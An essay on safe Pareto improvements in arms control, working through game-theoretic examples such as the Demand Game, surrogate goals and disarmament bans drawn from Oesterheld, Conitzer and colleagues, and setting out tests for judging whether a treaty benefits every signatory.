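# Safe Pareto Improvements in Arms Control: When Every Party Gains by Its Own Lights

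## What does it mean for every party to an arms agreement to gain?

Arms control is cooperation between military rivals to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. An agreement may cap the number of missiles on each side, ban a class of weapon, or let one side's inspectors into the other's bases. The signatories remain rivals and may still go to war. They sign because unrestrained competition is dangerous and expensive, and some of that danger and expense benefits neither of them.

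People disagree about what arms limits are for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts their answers by what they think causes wars. Those who blame arms industries and the militarist politics around them want disarmament. Others blame weapons that reward striking first, and want stability. The essay puts the classical theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in this group. They argued that negotiators could build a stable balance of terror, which in practice meant restricting weapons that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, such as large, accurate missiles and missile defences. Neither government would then have much reason to strike first in a crisis. Still others blame aggressive states and want an advantage over them, which a government can pursue by negotiating stricter limits on the adversary, or equal limits on a technology that the adversary is better at.

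Schelling and Halperin's kind of agreement should benefit both signatories, while an agreement written for advantage benefits one at the other's expense. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, policymakers have usually pursued several of these purposes at once, so a treaty that both states signed may still have left one of them worse off. Game theory offers a demanding standard for judging this, the safe Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without it, however the contest would otherwise have gone. Looking first at where weaker standards fail helps explain why anyone would want one this demanding.

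### Two pictures of an arms race

In game theory, a game describes a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It lists the parties, the actions open to each, and each party's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is by that party's own values.

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The payoffs below come from the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), with the actions renamed to fit an arms race. Each pair lists A's payoff first.

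| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better for A whatever B does, so refraining is strictly dominated. The same holds for B, so both build and each gets 2. This outcome is an equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as one where nobody would have benefited by unilaterally choosing a different move. According to the encyclopedia, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so A does not have to guess B's intentions.

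The default, meaning what would happen without an agreement, is therefore that both sides build. A mutual ban moves each from 2 to 3, which is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes no party worse off and at least one better off. Each side would still be tempted to cheat, because it would get 4 by building in secret while the other kept its word. One remedy is repeated interaction. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of reconnaissance satellites, where each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone under the implicit threat that the other would retaliate against its own. The threat works only if both states care enough about the future.

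Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a harder case. Two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each can send an army to demand it or merely guard its existing borders.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Neither action dominates. A country does better by demanding if its rival holds back (2 rather than 1) and by holding back if its rival demands (0 rather than −3). In two of the game's three equilibria, one country takes the desert and the other yields. Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it takes the desert, and may sincerely expect the other to back down.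 In the third equilibrium, each demands with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium results when a game has several, and Oesterheld and Conitzer maintain that for many games nobody has a convincing answer.

A treaty that forbids invasion forces would fix the result at 1 for each country. Compared with war, both gain 4. Compared with an outcome in which Aliceland would have taken the desert, Aliceland loses 1 and Bobbesia gains 1. If *a* is the probability that Aliceland would have prevailed, *b* the probability that Bobbesia would have, and *w* the probability of war, then Aliceland's expected gain from the treaty is 4*w* + *b* − *a*, and Bobbesia's is 4*w* + *a* − *b*. If both governments put war at 10% and each side's chance of prevailing at 45%, each expects to gain 0.4. But if each government puts its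 own chance of prevailing at 80%, its rival's at 10% and war at 10%, each expects to lose 0.3 and both refuse. The two cases differ only in the governments' beliefs about who would prevail.

### What a government counts as a gain

A party gains "by its own lights" when an agreement makes it better off, judged by its own values and beliefs. Its values determine how good each outcome is, and its beliefs determine how likely each one is. Whether a government gains does not depend on whether outsiders think it should care more about its neighbours or less about prestige.

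In arms control, a state may value its lead over a rival as well as its own safety and wealth. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist in the realist tradition, argued that states are "defensive positionalists" whose basic aim is to stop others from improving their relative position, and that they will turn down a large gain if the partner's gain is larger. Suppose a state's payoff from a treaty is its own gain minus *k* times the rival's gain, where *k* measures how much the state minds that gain. If the treaty saves each state an amount *s*, each values it at *s* − *ks*, or (1 − *k*)*s*. The whole saving counts when *k* is 0, and half of it counts when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1, each state counts the other's gain as an equal loss to itself, so no treaty could make both better off.

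This would also undercut a standard reason for thinking that rivals can usually find a bargain. Fighting typically destroys resources, as Powell (2006) notes, so war leaves less to divide, and two states could in principle avoid it and share what it would have destroyed. But if both states have *k* = 1, destruction that falls equally on them takes away nothing that either cares about.

Few pairs of states are that hostile, though, and Grieco's own formula is milder. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) examined a version in which a state's payoff is its own gain minus *k* times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Equal savings leave no gap, so each state counts its saving in full whatever the value of *k*. Lieshout also tried a case in which a state expects to gain 25 units from cooperating and its partner expects to gain 60. With *k* at 0.7, the state's payoff is 25 −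 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it still agrees. Lieshout took this as a flaw in the formula, since Grieco's stated rule implied that the state would refuse.

Grieco's formula can be rearranged as a multiple of the simpler one, with a weight of *k*/(1 + *k*) on the rival's gain. That weight stays below 1 however large *k* becomes, so states concerned about relative position can still both gain from a balanced agreement, except in the extreme case. If the benefits are uneven, the side that gains less may count the agreement as a loss.

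Two other points limit how far concern for relative gains obstructs agreement. Lieshout objected that Grieco had left out the default: a state will accept an alliance that does far more for its partner if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two, or when the underlying situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. A two-power arms race is thus close to the worst case. With several rivals, a state that turns down a useful bargain with one gives up an advantage it could have used against the rest.

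### When both sign and both cannot be right

Governments sign treaties before they know how things will turn out, so whether a government expects to gain depends on its beliefs as well as its values. The obvious test of mutual gain, the *ordinary test*, is whether each signatory expects, given its own values and beliefs, to do better with the agreement than without it. This test is weak because any treaty that well-informed governments sign freely should pass it.

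Suppose a treaty bans one kind of missile, so both sides spend the money on another kind instead. The state that takes the lead in the new missile will be 3 units better off than it would have been without the treaty, and the other will be 3 units worse off. Each government thinks it has a two in three chance of leading. Each therefore expects to gain 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3 = 1, so both sign, and the treaty passes the ordinary test. But the two governments' chances of leading add up to more than one, so at least one of them has misjudged. The treaty produces no net gain, because it only moves 3 units from the state that falls behind to the state that leads.

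The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity". *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone votes for the bridge, but Mongin thinks an outside funder should give the vote no weight, because the reasons behind it are opposed. The governments in the missile treaty likewise want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs about which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out, leaving them with the same preference.

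Mongin showed that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, such cases arise whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. Military rivals nearly always meet both conditions. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of a decision to go to war when both sides are confident, which passes the ordinary test as easily as a treaty does.

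Mongin's remedy, to disregard any unanimity whose reasons conflict, would be too severe for arms control, where rivals want different things almost by definition. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) made a finer distinction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* by comparing two deals. In one, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year; Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3. In the other, Agnes wants to start a company that she thinks has a 0.9 chance of success, but she will not risk her own million dollars. Barry, an investor who can afford the risk, puts the chance at only 0.3 and still finds half the profit worth the stake. Both pairs disagree about the odds, but the bet exists only because of the disagreement, while Barry would fund the company even more gladly if he agreed with Agnes.

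Gilboa and colleagues turned this contrast into a definition with two conditions. Everyone affected must prefer the change given their actual beliefs, and there must also be some single belief that, if they all held it, would still lead them all to prefer the change. The definition allows differences in taste because, they argue, tastes cannot be wrong, whereas two incompatible probabilities cannot both be right. Someone who thinks probabilities only summarise choices and do not represent beliefs would reject this distinction, and Gilboa and colleagues concede that this view is coherent. But it is hard to hold about intelligence estimates, because governments revise them when new evidence comes in and criticise them when they prove mistaken.

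They wrote mainly about financial trades, but their second condition carries over to treaties as the *shared-belief test*, which requires that every signatory gain in expectation on some single set of beliefs. The gains then do not depend on the parties disagreeing about who will win. The missile treaty fails this test. If *p* is the probability that A comes to lead, A's expected gain is 6*p* − 3 and B's is 3 − 6*p*, so no value of *p* makes both positive. If the treaty also saved each state 1 unit of spending, the gains would be 6*p* − 2 and 4 − 6*p*, and any *p* between one third and two thirds would make both positive. The treaty would then pass the test, even if the governments were as overconfident as before.

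Someone studying an old treaty can apply this test without knowing what leaders privately believed, but they do need to estimate what each outcome was worth to each state. Gilboa and colleagues proved that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties, at least one possible outcome has a higher weighted sum of payoffs with the change than without it. The treaty fails this test in the pure missile bet because equally weighted payoffs sum to zero whichever side leads. What an outcome was worth to a government is often a guess too, and a wrong guess can make the result of the test wrong.

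The test is also lenient, because a treaty can pass it because of a belief that neither government holds or would take seriously. Gilboa and colleagues discuss stricter definitions, including one from Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong that admits only beliefs between those of the parties. Gilboa and colleagues defend their looser rule by arguing that if each party may be mistaken, all of them may be. Governments facing a new weapon may also have no definite probabilities, and Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original definition may be too narrow for parties in that position.

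Even when the probabilities are sound, a state can expect to gain from an agreement and still lose. The revised missile treaty passes both tests, but the state that falls behind under it ends up 2 units worse off than if it had never signed.

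## When is such a gain "safe"?

A safe Pareto improvement rules out losses of that kind. Oesterheld and Conitzer define it for parties that act through representatives. In their story, the parliaments of Aliceland and Bobbesia each appoint a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert, and tell it to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country. The parliaments trust the commissions to choose well but cannot predict their choices, and war remains possible. The parliaments would like to change their instructions in a way that cannot leave either country worse off.

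### The formal definition

Call the original game Γ, and let *u* stand for the countries' payoffs. Let Π be the rule that determines which outcome the representatives reach in any game they play. Nobody knows this rule, so the default, Π(Γ), is uncertain. The parliaments can forbid some actions, and they can tell the commissions to value outcomes differently from the way the countries value them. This gives the commissions a new game, Γˢ. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's Definition 1, Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

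*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold for every country, and *u* always refers to the countries' real payoffs, whatever numbers the commissions use. Each parliament must be certain that its country will do at least as well under the new instructions as it would have under the old ones, but it doesn't have to know who will get the desert.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid estimating each country's expected payoff from the default and looking for a deal that beats it, because the parliaments delegated precisely so that they would not have to evaluate the game. In a later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they call equilibrium selection "probably unsolvable". Economists call this kind of situation, where people cannot attach probabilities to the outcomes, Knightian uncertainty. A parliament in that position can still prefer one instruction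 to another if the first does at least as well under every model of how the commissions behave, and better under at least one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that, in practice, governments may misreport what they believe about the default, since a government that claims to expect victory is in effect telling its rival to back down.

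### How to compare two games without predicting either

Showing that one game is safely better than another requires knowing something about how their outcomes are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a claim about this relation an *outcome correspondence*. For example, one might claim that if the commissions would go to war in the original game, the two leaders would clash in the new one. Formally, a correspondence Φ assigns to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of Γˢ, and the claim is that if that outcome would occur in Γ, the outcome of Γˢ would be in the assigned set. A set with one member gives a precise prediction, and an empty set means that the original outcome would never occur. If every set contains all the outcomes of Γˢ, the claim is true but useless. Correspondences can also be chained, so if one connects Γ to a second game and another connects that game to a third, together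 they connect Γ to the third.

A correspondence is Pareto-improving if every outcome of Γˢ is at least as good for every party as the outcomes of Γ matched with it. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ exactly when there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from Γ to Γˢ.

To prove this, first suppose there is such a correspondence. The outcome of Γˢ belongs to the set matched with the outcome Γ would have had, and everything in that set is at least as good for everyone, so nobody loses. Now suppose that Γˢ is an SPI. We can match each outcome of Γ with all the outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good for everyone. Because nobody ever loses, the outcome of Γˢ always falls in the matched set, so the matching is a valid correspondence, and it is Pareto-improving by construction.

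Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the same reasoning works for any two uncertain outcomes, even if they do not come from games, which is why the theorem matters for treaties. Anyone who claims that a treaty was safe is also claiming to know how the world with the treaty relates to the world without it.

### The two assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions to establish correspondences. The first is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action does not change how they play the rest of the game. One can repeat the deletion, since some actions become dominated only after others are deleted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version of an arms race, this assumption alone is enough to show that a mutual ban is an SPI, because it leaves mutual building as the only possible default.

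The second assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way once all dominated actions have been removed. Two games are isomorphic if one can match up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game equal its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and with a constant added. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer's later paper, every payoff *x* in one game of Chicken becomes 2*x* + 4 in another. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers, but every comparison between risky options stays the same. If Alice's commission would back down in the first game, the assumption implies that it also backs down in the second.

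Two games can match in more than one way. Rock–paper–scissors is isomorphic to itself if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes rock, but this doesn't mean that someone who plays rock also plays paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that one of the possible matchings holds, and they prove that if one of them is Pareto-improving, all of them are. To argue that the two assumptions are consistent, they describe players who would satisfy both. Each player has an endless book with one page for every possible game structure. The player deletes the dominated actions from the game it faces, finds the page for the structure that remains, and follows the advice there.

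Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, proved that only two kinds of SPI exist under these assumptions. In a *simple* SPI, such as the ban in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everything that could happen in the new game is at least as good for everyone as everything that could happen in the old one. In an *isomorphism* SPI, such as the one in the desert dispute, the new game has the same structure as the old one, and each outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart.

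### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the desert dispute the Demand Game. Each country can send an army to demand the desert or use it to guard existing borders. It can also have no army, and either send only its leader to demand the desert or make no demand. Aliceland chooses the row, Bobbesia chooses the column, and Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Army, demand | Army, hold back | Leader, demand | No army, no demand |
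|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, hold back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Leader, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, no demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army gets −5 against a country that has one, because the armed country can invade it. Both armed actions do better than both unarmed actions whatever the rival does, so the unarmed actions are strictly dominated, and the first assumption lets us delete them. This leaves the top left quarter, which is the game of Chicken.

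Now suppose the parliaments agree to raise no armies. They also instruct their commissions to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were war. They might do this by paying the commissions as little after a clash as they would after a war. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that kept its army could invade one that had sent only its leader.

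The commissions' payoffs without armies now match those in the top left quarter of the table. The two games are isomorphic, so by the second assumption the commissions play them the same way. If both would have sent armies to demand the desert, both now send leaders to demand it. If only Alice's commission would have made a demand, only hers makes one now. But the countries' real payoffs come from the bottom right quarter, where a clash is harmless.

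| What the commissions do | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff from a clash changes, rising from −3 to 1. Neither country does worse in any row, so the new instructions are an SPI, and both countries gain if war was possible. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand with probability 1/4. With armies, each country's expected payoff is (1/16 × −3) + (3/16 × 2) + (3/16 × 0) + (9/16 × 1) = 0.75. Without armies, the first term becomes 1/16 × 1, and the total rises to 1.

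The gain does not depend on that equilibrium. If *w* is the probability of war, each country expects to gain 4*w*, regardless of who it thinks would have won. The overconfident governments each expected to lose 0.3 from a treaty fixing the result at 1, but each would expect to gain 0.4 from the SPI.

The instruction to treat a clash as war is essential. Suppose the parliaments banned armies but let the commissions count a clash at its true value of 1. Demanding would then be better whatever the other leader did, so both leaders would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country that would have taken the desert under the default would end up with 1 less.

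Too small a penalty also fails. If the commissions counted a clash as −1, each would demand with probability 1/2 in the symmetric equilibrium, up from 1/4. A country that would have taken the desert unopposed might then face a rival that also demands it.

### Where the idea came from

The method of removing a disaster while keeping its effect on bargaining began as a proposal about threats. Oesterheld first proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came to a similar idea independently.

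Tobias Baumann gave the first published account in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), suggesting that an agent could add to its values a "surrogate goal" that it had not previously cared about. Ideally, anyone who wanted to threaten the agent would then threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out the threat would damage nothing the agent had originally valued. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the Demand Game as something like a two-sided surrogate goal, since both sides treat a harmless clash as they would a war.

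For a surrogate goal to work, the agent must give in to threats against that goal as readily as it would have given in to the original threats. The threatener must also find the new target at least slightly more attractive than the old one. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. The same problem affects the Demand Game, where the penalty for a clash has to match the losses from war.

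Economists and sociologists had already studied players who escape a Prisoner's Dilemma by changing their own preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss work by Amartya Sen (1974) and Werner Raub (1990), in which players adopt a preference for cooperating with anyone who cooperates. They point out that Raub assumed the default was known, whereas an SPI is useful because the default is unknown.

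There may be much older precedents in warfare. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which warriors among the Plains peoples of North America won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. DiGiovanni acknowledges that both differ from SPIs in important ways.

### A broader definition

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original definition, representatives play the true game by default, and the change is to give them a different game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) removes both restrictions. It defines an SPI as a transformation **f** of the parties' strategies. For every combination of strategies **p** that the parties might originally have used, each party must do at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**, and for at least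 one combination, some party must do strictly better.

Their main example is renegotiation. Each party keeps its original strategy but adds a fallback. If the original strategies would lead to an outcome that the parties could jointly improve on, and both propose the same improvement, they take it. Otherwise they follow their original strategies. In the desert example, both countries would decide what to do exactly as before. But if both were about to send armies to demand the desert, both would hold back, and each would get 1 instead of −3.

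This definition covers a wider range of agreements, including ones in which nobody gives a representative new goals, which is helpful for arms control. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that a promise to change a representative's goals is hard to make credible, because others would need to see how the representative makes decisions, and they cannot see how a government's leaders think. They prefer promises that outsiders can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain weapons.

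The broader definition also covers more alternatives. Under the original definition, the new instructions are safe only compared with telling the representatives to play the true game, so a country might still have done better with some third instruction. DiGiovanni discusses this problem as the "justification gap". A transformation that helps the parties whatever strategies they started with avoids the problem, because the third instruction is one of the possible starting points.

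DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow the parties to have definite beliefs, including mistaken ones. If a party would do at least as well in every case, it cannot expect to do worse, however wrong its probabilities are. It may still refuse if it worries that a willingness to renegotiate would encourage its rival to bargain harder.

Whether an agreement is safe can depend on how finely one divides the default into outcomes. In another of their examples, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory agree to a lottery in which A's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. If "war" counts as a single outcome with an average payoff, both parties gain, because they keep the same prospects and avoid the destruction. But if "A wins the war" and "B wins the war" count as separate outcomes, the lottery may not be safe, since A might lose the lottery when it would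 have won the war. The parties also have to agree on the odds of victory, which may be what they disagree about.

### Where the assumptions break down

The second assumption fails when players consider something other than payoffs. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out because of its name, history or setting. Suppose Bobbesia has always backed down before Aliceland's army because of a war it once lost. Everyone expects it to back down again, so by default Aliceland takes the desert and gets 2. But that history may not affect a dispute between two leaders without armies. If both leaders demand the desert, Aliceland gets only 1, so the change was not safe.

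Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of a game should include any context that affects decisions. The assumption then applies only if the context carries over along with the payoffs. This is reasonable in theory, but it makes real cases harder to judge, because disputes between states involve many precedents, borders and alliances.

Removing the danger can also change what the parties are competing for. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Chicken, in which drivers win admiration because they accept a grave risk. If everyone knew the cars could not collide, winning would earn no admiration. A government that stands firm in a dangerous crisis may gain prestige for the same reason, and a harmless contest might not bring it the same prestige.

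Repeated play undermines the first assumption, because the threat of retaliation can make states refrain even though refraining is dominated in a single round. The default may then already be mutual restraint, with a payoff of 3 each. A formal ban whose inspections reduced each state's payoff by 0.5 would leave both with 2.5, which is better than an arms race but worse than the informal restraint it replaced. Military rivals usually deal with each other repeatedly, so the claim that a treaty's default was an unrestrained race needs evidence.

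The first assumption can also fail if the representatives can make their own commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a game in which one player can steal a shared resource or refrain, and the other can control access to the resource or leave it open. Stealing is always better for the first player, so the second controls access, and their payoffs are 1 and 2. If the first player can bind itself to refrain, the second leaves access open and both get 4. Refraining is strictly dominated, yet a player who can make a binding promise would choose it. States make such promises through alliances, deployments and public pledges. An analyst who deletes every dominated action may therefore delete one that a government would have taken.

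### How to judge a treaty

The *strict test* applies the idea of an SPI to treaties. An agreement passes if every signatory does at least as well as it would have done in every default outcome that was live for it. An outcome was live for a government if the government took it seriously enough to plan, budget or gather intelligence for it. Some such limit is necessary because one can always imagine a stroke of luck, such as a rival's sudden collapse, that would have made a signatory better off without the treaty.

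The strict test can give a different result from the ordinary and shared-belief tests. The table shows the results of all three for the examples so far, assuming that each government is overconfident about the missile race and the desert, and that the Prisoner's Dilemma is played only once.

| Agreement | Ordinary test | Shared-belief test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile ban that only shifts the lead | Pass | Fail | Fail |
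| Missile ban that also saves each state 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Treaty fixing the desert payoffs at 1 each | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Leaders without armies, with a clash treated as war | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mutual ban in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A treaty can fail the strict test and still be good. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the default is equally likely to give the players 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, so each expects 2. The players could instead agree on an outcome that gives each 3. Both would gain on average, but whoever would have received 4 would lose 1. No SPI can give both players an expected payoff of 3. The strict test ignores how large or how likely a loss is, so a treaty that greatly reduced the risk of nuclear war could fail because of a small loss in an unlikely case.

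Oesterheld and Conitzer left the search for existing real-world uses of SPIs to future research. No published study appears to have applied the formal definition to actual arms treaties. The verdicts on particular treaties that follow are therefore new judgements, and each is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

The first step is to establish what each signatory thought might happen without the treaty. The best evidence is building programmes, budgets, war plans and intelligence estimates from before the signing. Later events are a poor guide, because the signatories could not have known of them and the treaty may have helped to cause them. Documents can show which outcomes officials expected or feared, but not which would have happened.

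The next step is to apply the ordinary test. If a government signed freely, that is some evidence that it expected to gain, and its internal assessments can show why. Speeches and negotiating records are less reliable, since Sauerberg and Oesterheld's point about posturing applies to anything a rival might hear. Even secret memoranda may mislead, because officials write them partly to win arguments with colleagues.

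The shared-belief test depends more on what each outcome was worth than on what leaders privately thought. Budgets can show how much money a treaty saved, and technical studies can show whether it made accidents or surprise attacks less likely. If both sides shared in these benefits, there may well be a belief under which both gained. Documents are much less helpful for judging the value of prestige or a military lead, which governments seldom express in terms comparable to money or safety.

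Documents can more easily show that a treaty failed the strict test than that it passed. If they show that even one government had a realistic plan to win a race with sacrifices it was willing to make, and that the treaty gave it less than winning would have, then the treaty was not safe for that government. Showing that a treaty passed requires comparing every realistic outcome without the treaty with what the treaty would have produced in the same circumstances. At most one of these outcomes actually happened, so the comparison depends partly on assumptions about how governments behave, which archives cannot confirm.

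## Can giving up weapons be a safe Pareto improvement?

In the Demand Game, the parliaments gave up their armies and also told their commissions to treat a harmless clash as war. A rival can check for armies far more easily than for private instructions, so states will find it easier to agree on a *disarmament commitment* alone. This is a binding promise not to take certain actions, such as building or deploying a weapon. It can be an SPI by itself, depending on the payoffs in the contest that remains.

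### Three bans

Suppose states A and B dispute some territory. As in the game of Chicken, each can dare (press its claim by force) or swerve (give way). Each also chooses between heavy and light arms. The payoffs are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

| | B heavy, dares | B heavy, swerves | B light, dares | B light, swerves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A heavy, dares** | −10, −10 | 5, 0 | 8, −12 | 8, −12 |
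| **A heavy, swerves** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, −12 | 8, −12 |
| **A light, dares** | −12, 8 | −12, 8 | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **A light, swerves** | −12, 8 | −12, 8 | 1, 6 | 3, 3 |

Against a heavily armed rival, a state gets −12 with light arms and at least −10 with heavy arms. Against a lightly armed rival, it gets 8 with heavy arms and at most 6 with light arms. Light arms are therefore strictly dominated, so by default both states arm heavily and play the game of Chicken in the top left quarter.

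If both states ban heavy arms, they play the bottom right quarter, where every payoff is 1 higher, perhaps because light arms are cheaper. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect which risks are worth taking. In the symmetric equilibrium, each state dares with probability 3/13 whether its arms are heavy or light. If states play isomorphic games in the same way, whoever would have won still wins, and each state ends up 1 better off. The ban is an SPI even though each state, left to itself, would always choose heavy arms.

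A ban can make war impossible and still not be a safe Pareto improvement. This happens in the Demand Game if the parliaments ban armies but leave the commissions' instructions unchanged. Each country then gets 1 for certain, when one of them might have won 2 without the ban. Either country would have given way only to avoid war, so the ban takes away the advantage of the one that would have stood firm.

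Under the third ban, the states in the heavily armed contest give up only their most destructive weapons, so a clash gives each of them a payoff of −3 instead of −10. The other payoffs stay at 5, 0 and 2. If a state's rival dares with probability *p*, daring is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* before the ban and 5(1 − *p*) − 3*p* after it. Swerving is worth 2(1 − *p*) either way. In the symmetric equilibrium, daring and swerving are worth the same, so *p* is 3/13 before the ban and 1/2 after it. The ban raises the chance of war from about 5% to 25% and lowers each state's expected payoff from 1.54 to 1, even though each war does less than a third of the damage. Strategists have a related worry, called the stability–instability paradox, that making the worst kind of war less likely encourages smaller ones.

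The third ban is not always harmful. If everyone already knew that B would swerve, A would get 5 and B would get 0 with or without the ban. But the states cannot be certain which equilibrium they would have reached without the ban, so they cannot be certain that it leaves both at least as well off.

The first ban worked because it saved both states the same amount whoever won. Weapons that mostly add expense are therefore the best candidates for a safe ban. Weapons that determine how bad a war would be, or who would win it, are harder to ban safely. Even the first ban would fail if A's advantage depended on heavy arms, because the contest with light arms would then have a different structure.

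### Bans in the formal theory

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study disarmament commitments in general in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. To test a ban, one removes the banned actions from the game, then deletes strictly dominated actions from both the resulting game and the original, and compares the two. The ban is an SPI if they meet the conditions for either a simple SPI or an isomorphism SPI, both described earlier. The order matters because banning one action can make a previously dominated action worth using.

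Their example is a contract negotiation in which Alice and Bob each make a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, can also put loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Loopholes benefit Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob expects them and insists on a simple contract. If Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes, and breaking the promise would ruin her reputation, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. They then bargain over a flexible one, and for every pair of demands, each gets a payoff exactly 1 higher than before. If both make medium demands, for instance, each gets 5 instead of 4.

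Only Alice gives anything up, and she gains because her restraint lets Bob drop a burdensome precaution. In a military equivalent, a state would scrap a weapon suited to surprise attack so that its rival could stop keeping forces on constant alert. This would be safe if neither change affected who would win a dispute.

The published payoffs leave a small gap in the argument. Once Alice has given up loopholes, Bob gets the same payoff from simple and flexible contracts, so strict dominance doesn't rule out the simple ones. Giving Bob a slightly higher payoff from flexible contracts would fix this.

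Finding safe bans is computationally hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete. Given a ban and the matching between old and new actions, a computer can confirm quickly that the ban is safe, meaning in time that grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. No known method for finding safe bans is that fast. Testing a particular ban without the matching is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of determining whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Computer scientists generally think graph isomorphism is easier than NP-complete problems, but they know of no method that solves it quickly in this sense.

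These results matter less in practice than they might seem to. If each state has 10 actions and must keep at least one, there are about a million possible joint bans, which a computer can search. With 20 actions each, there are about a trillion. Negotiators usually discuss a short list of weapons, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that limiting how many actions the parties can ban makes the search no harder than graph isomorphism.

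A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the exact payoffs. Two games are isomorphic only if their payoffs match exactly after scaling and shifting, and no intelligence agency can tell whether a state's payoff from war would be -10 or -8. If the match is only approximate, the assumption that states play isomorphic games in the same way does not apply. One can still argue that governments would behave similarly in both games, but the theorem does not support that prediction.

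### Disarming in turns

So far both sides have disarmed at once. Real states often disarm in stages, and the first to move may leave itself exposed. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) analyse players who take turns giving up actions. At any point a player can stop, and both then play the game with the actions they have left.

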